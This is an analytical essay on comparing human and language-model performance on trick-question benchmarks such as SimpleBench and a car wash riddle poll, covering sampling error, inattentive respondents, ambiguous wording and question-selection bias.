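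The human figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points if we treat the 225 answers as independent. The true error is probably larger, because a careful person tends to do well on all 25 questions. Combining the two errors gives √(2.6² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points, which is twice the gap of 1.8 points. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is also smaller than its combined error of about 3.4. To detect a real difference of 1.8 points with the usual confidence, the team would need roughly 3,500 independent answers from each side.

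These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Someone interested only in these 213 questions could take the model's score as nearly exact, but the human baseline would still depend on which nine people took part. In both cases, the results don't support the claim on the SimpleBench Team's page that people outperform every tested model, nor do they show that models outperform people.

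Other researchers have used both weaker and stronger designs. For *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deduction, 18 people answered seven questions each, one at each level of difficulty. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 83% across the levels with no clear pattern, and the paper acknowledges that 18 answers per level are too few to support a conclusion. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions, so none of them could score higher by getting easier questions. They scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, but five similar scores don't show how the wider public would do.

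Even with good data, the human score depends on how researchers calculate it. A panel can collectively solve every question while its members solve only half on average. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, lists the human score as 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, uses the test's technical paper to argue that it should be about 53%.

### Ten thousand people and a car wash

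Opper asked the survey company Rapidata to put the car wash riddle to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", according to Wunderlich, who had expected a much higher share. The poll had far more participants than SimpleBench but only one question. Its standard error is less than half a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty is about why people chose the answers they did.

Some participants may not have read the question. After felix089 posted the results on the forum Hacker News as *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a reader objected that nothing filtered out people who just pick the first answer. felix089 replied that Rapidata screens its participants in general, and Rapidata wrote that its staff were surprised by the result.

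The possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share g of people press a button at random and a share a of the others choose "drive". The poll would then find

(1 − g)a + g/2 = 0.715

If 10% of the sample pressed at random, 73.9% of the attentive people chose "drive". For all the attentive people to have chosen it, 57% of the sample would have had to press at random, which is hard to believe. Careless people may instead favour one button. If 10% of the sample always pressed "walk", 79.4% of the attentive people chose "drive", and if that 10% always pressed "drive", 68.3% did.

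For comparison, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) recruited 140 psychology students and dropped 16 for inattention. Fourteen had failed at least one of three very easy check questions, and two had answered in under five seconds on average. People on a commercial panel may be less careful, especially if they are rewarded for finishing rather than for being right. One Hacker News reader wondered how the panel would do on "what is 1 + 1", and including that question would have been an easy way to estimate g.

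Inattention and rewards can't explain every low human score. For *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), 87 unpaid people answered a mixed set of questions. The researchers expected them to score about 90%, but they scored 70.1%. Some fell for the trick questions, and their wrong answers were often identical or very similar to the models'.

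Wunderlich compared the poll with GPT-5, which recommended driving in seven of ten attempts, and concluded that the model was about as reliable as the average person. But the two percentages measure different things. Each person in the poll answered once, so perhaps 71.5% of them would say "drive" every time and the rest never would, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same question. Ten attempts are also very few, so the model's true rate could be from about 40% to 90%.

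The forced choice also matters because people puzzled by the question still had to choose an answer, which the poll counted as an opinion about cars. The models had the same two options but also had to give their reasoning.

### Questions with more than one sensible reading

Some answers marked wrong would be right if the question were slightly different. Alexander defended GPT-3's answer about the keys at the pub on these grounds, since "My keys are now" suggests that they have moved.

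In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes the same argument about a prompt that begins "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". Marcus wanted "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey, but GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that no American tells another, in English, that they are fluent in English, so somebody who mentions being fluent probably means another language. GPT-3's continuation fit this reading, describing the speaker as a proud Latina. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

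Alexander's defence works only when the answer makes sense on some reading. It excuses "in my purse", but not GPT-2's tower in England.

The car wash question is difficult because a listener assumes that a sincere question offers a real choice. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that either would work, so the listener looks for a situation in which that is true. Perhaps the car is already there, or the person means another car. One Hacker News reader suggested that the "car wash" might be a bottle of cleaning fluid at the end of the driveway. Others thought the only sensible reply was to ask what the person meant.

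Another reader replied that the question contains everything needed to answer it. People do usually understand the intended meaning. In the 2023 study with 87 people, some questions seemed too vague to have one answer, but most participants read them as the researchers intended.

Language models can also use context to fill in missing information. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models on incomplete instructions. When the speaker reliably expected them to fill the gap from context, GPT did so 98% of the time, Claude 92% and Gemini 89%. When the speaker often meant something else, the models still favoured the likely reading but began to vary their choices. With an unreliable speaker, some people kept to the likely reading with less confidence and others started to guess. A model that looks for a sensible purpose behind an odd question is therefore doing what people do, but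 this useful habit can lead it to answer a riddle wrongly.

For the car wash, though, the models' explanations show that ambiguity was seldom the main problem. Wunderlich found that when models answered wrongly, they nearly always recommended walking because the distance was short. They didn't mention a second car or a car already at the wash. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through, which works only if the car is already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to misunderstanding the question. It wrote that driving would make sense only if the car had to go into an automatic wash, then chose walking.

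Clearer questions did not solve the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still wrong in 14 of 20 attempts when Jo told it where the car was parked. Li and colleagues tried six wordings, so one awkward phrase is unlikely to be the cause. A Hacker News reader found that adding "Hint: trick question" led a version of Grok 4.1 to choose driving, while Claude Haiku still recommended walking. Grok's change fits the ambiguity explanation because the hint removes the assumption that the question is sincere, but the hint could equally have made the model check its answer.

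*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* argues that earlier research overestimated people and underestimated models on questions about short sentences. Both people and the weaker models particularly struggled with questions that invited an inference that might be reasonable. If the same wording misleads both, a model's mistake is poor evidence of a defect found only in models.

### What a fair comparison needs

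People and models should get the same wording, the same options and similar help. Neither of the two human figures meets this standard.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench questions | 25 each | All of them, five times |
| SimpleBench instructions | A warning about traps | An instruction to pick the most realistic answer |
| SimpleBench working | Pen and paper, about three minutes a question | Written reasoning |
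| Car wash poll | One press of a button | Ten attempts, with written reasons |

A task can favour models or people even when both do it under identical conditions. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave people the task that language models train on, guessing the next piece of a text, and people did worse than even small models. That doesn't mean the small models understood the texts better. GPT-2 was doing this task when it continued Marcus's stories, so researchers collecting a human baseline for those prompts would have to tell people whether to continue the story naturally or say where the keys really are. MentalMap's volunteers were at a disadvantage for a different reason, since they could not take notes on a long description that the models could consult throughout.

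A comparison also needs enough people, and adding questions is a poor substitute for adding people. Suppose people's true scores on SimpleBench vary with a standard deviation of eight points. If nine people answered 25 questions each, their average would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. Having all nine answer all 213 questions would reduce it only to 2.8, but having 100 people answer 25 each would reduce it to 1.1. Larger studies are possible. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had 458 participants. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in their design and reporting.

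Test writers should check that people agree on the answer to a question before including it. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) asked people questions from several existing tests, mostly on social and moral subjects. They agreed with the official answers 88% of the time on simple ethical questions but only 45% of the time on social support. When agreement is that low, a model that matches the answer key isn't necessarily thinking as people do. People probably agree more about where a marble is, but the car wash riddle might not pass a strict check. CORE-100 required at least four of five people to agree on an answer. If 71.5% of people say "drive", as in the poll, there is only a 56% chance that at least four of five would say it.

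The choice of questions should not depend on one model's mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each have a 90% chance of answering any of 1,000 riddles correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a critic keeps only the roughly 100 riddles the model got wrong, the person will have answered about 90 of them correctly and the model none. Keeping only the riddles the person got wrong would reverse the result.

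Real selection is less extreme but common. Kelly and colleagues chose their elementary questions partly for "Shock Value", meaning how surprising it would be if a leading model failed. The SimpleBench Team wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for the models of the time, so some of the large gap between people and models in 2024 came from the choice of questions. This affects Claude Fable 5.1 less, because it did not exist when the team chose its original questions.
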